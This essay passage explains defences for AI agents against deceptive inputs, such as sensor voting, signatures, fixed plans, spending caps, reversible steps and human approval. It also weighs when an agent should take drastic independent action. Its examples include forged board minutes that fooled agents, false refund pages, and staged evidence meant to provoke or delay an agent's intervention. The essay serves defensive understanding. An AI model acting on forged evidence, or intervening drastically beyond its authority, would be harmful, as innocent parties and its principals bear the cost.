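Suppose instead that three thermometers stand near one another and read 18°C, 18°C and 22°C because an attacker has heated the third. Their mean is 19.3°C, which is more than a degree too high, but their median, or middle reading, is still 18°C. If the attacker heats the third thermometer to 30°C, the mean rises to 22°C and the median does not change.

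If the attacker heats two thermometers to 22°C, the median becomes 22°C. The software can still detect that the instruments disagree by four degrees, but it cannot determine from the readings alone whether somebody heated two of them or cooled one. The median of an odd number of instruments stays within the range of the accurate readings as long as most of the instruments, such as three out of five, have not been tampered with.

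This protection depends on the attacker having to interfere with each instrument separately. Three thermometers on one post offer little protection, because one hair dryer could warm them all. Placing them in different parts of the city makes an attack harder, but the temperatures there may really differ, in which case the median describes the city rather than any one place. That would be more useful for a bet on the temperature of Paris than for a pilot who needs the temperature at the runway.

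Requiring agreement can also suppress a true warning. Suppose a building has three fire detectors, each with an independent 90% chance of detecting a fire. If any one of them can set off the alarm, the system misses one fire in 1,000, but an attacker can cause a false alarm by fooling only one detector. If two must agree, the attacker has to fool two, but the system misses 28 fires in 1,000.

Digital signatures protect a reading after the instrument has taken it. The instrument uses a secret key to compute a code from the reading and the time. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the code came from that instrument and that nobody has changed the reading since. A signature would have exposed the altered weather reports that messenger boys carried to newspapers in St. Louis. It would not stop someone from heating a thermometer with a hair dryer, because the thermometer would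 sign the heated reading like any other.

Content credentials apply the same idea to photographs, videos and documents. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits, and later changes that the record doesn't cover break the signature. The record can show that a particular camera took a picture at a stated time, but not that the scene was real, since a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged accident or of another screen. A missing record doesn't show that a file is fake, because many genuine files never had one and anyone can remove it.

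Signatures are most useful for establishing who issued something. Forged board minutes, like those that fooled the vending machine's agents, would fail if the agents accepted only minutes signed with a director's known key. The agents would still need a reliable list of directors and their keys from someone other than the person presenting the minutes.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Because any of these checks can fail, developers can also limit what an agent does with a false belief. Some security designs fix the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted material. If the plan contains no step for sending email, nothing on a web page can add one. Luo and colleagues point out that this can protect actions such as sending a report, but not the direction of research, because a research agent has to change its plan in response to what it reads. A fixed plan can also lead to a bad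 purchase. The plan "Compare the fares and buy the cheapest ticket" is harmless, but an agent following it will buy from the wrong seller if it believes the false refund promise.

For consequential requests, the agent can confirm the sender's authority through a separate channel. If an email announces a colleague's new address, the agent should check with the colleague using contact details it already had, since any phone number in the email may also be false. A hospital robot that reads a notice that its destination is closed can ask the nurses' station before taking the medicine elsewhere. Confirmation can still fail if the person who gives it is unreliable, as the vending machine case shows.

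Delay gives contrary evidence time to appear. An agent that waits a day before donating to a new charity gives journalists and other donors a chance to expose a fake. Waiting helps less with obscure subjects, because a correction may never appear.

A spending cap limits the loss even if the agent doesn't recognise the deception. The cap has to cover total spending over a period, because an attacker can get around a limit on each payment by taking many small ones. It also protects individual users better than it protects users as a group. If 1,000 agents with a £50 cap believe the same false page, no user loses more than £50, but the attacker can collect up to £50,000.

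Reversible steps make errors easier to correct. An agent can book a refundable ticket, save an email as a draft or pay by a method that lets the user dispute the charge. A kitchen robot that reads a notice that a mug is contaminated can set the mug aside instead of breaking it, which does little harm if the notice is false and is still a sensible response if it is true.

Human approval is the usual safeguard for irreversible actions. Kariyappa and colleagues list it as one possible response when PIPES finds a violation, though they tested only deletion. An approver who sees only "Buy the ticket for £10 after refund?" has the same false information as the agent. The request is more useful if it includes the claim the purchase depends on, who made it and what the agent failed to confirm. People who get frequent requests learn to approve them without reading, so developers have to reserve requests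 for decisions that matter.

Attackers could also exploit a model that intervenes on its own initiative, because forged evidence of a crime could lead it to harm an innocent party. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to set out how the company wants its models to behave, says that Claude often cannot verify who it is talking to or understand the wider situation, and that people use false contexts and impersonation to make it misbehave. It favours raising concerns or declining to continue over drastic independent action, and for now all but rules out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. If Claude found documents showing that a factory was poisoning a river, for example, it would raise the matter with the people it was working for rather than shut down the plant or contact the police by itself.

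If the documents are genuine, however, the poisoning continues while the model waits, and the people it consults may even be responsible. According to the constitution, excessive caution has real downsides. When forged and genuine documents look the same, no rule can prevent both acting on forgeries and delaying when the harm is real.

The balance depends on what each error costs. Suppose an agent that monitors a company's accounts sees signs that a thief is draining them. Waiting an hour for a manager will cost £10,000 if the theft is real, and freezing payments for that hour will cost £2,000 if it is not. Freezing payments is worthwhile if the chance that the theft is real is above one in six. If a wrongful freeze would cost £50,000 instead, the chance would have to be above five in six.

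A temporary freeze is therefore easier to justify than closing the accounts, which could do lasting damage if the evidence were false. Attackers can adapt to this rule too. Someone who wants to disrupt the company can stage signs of theft to trigger the freeze, and a real thief can stage reassuring evidence, such as a forged approval, to keep the agent waiting.
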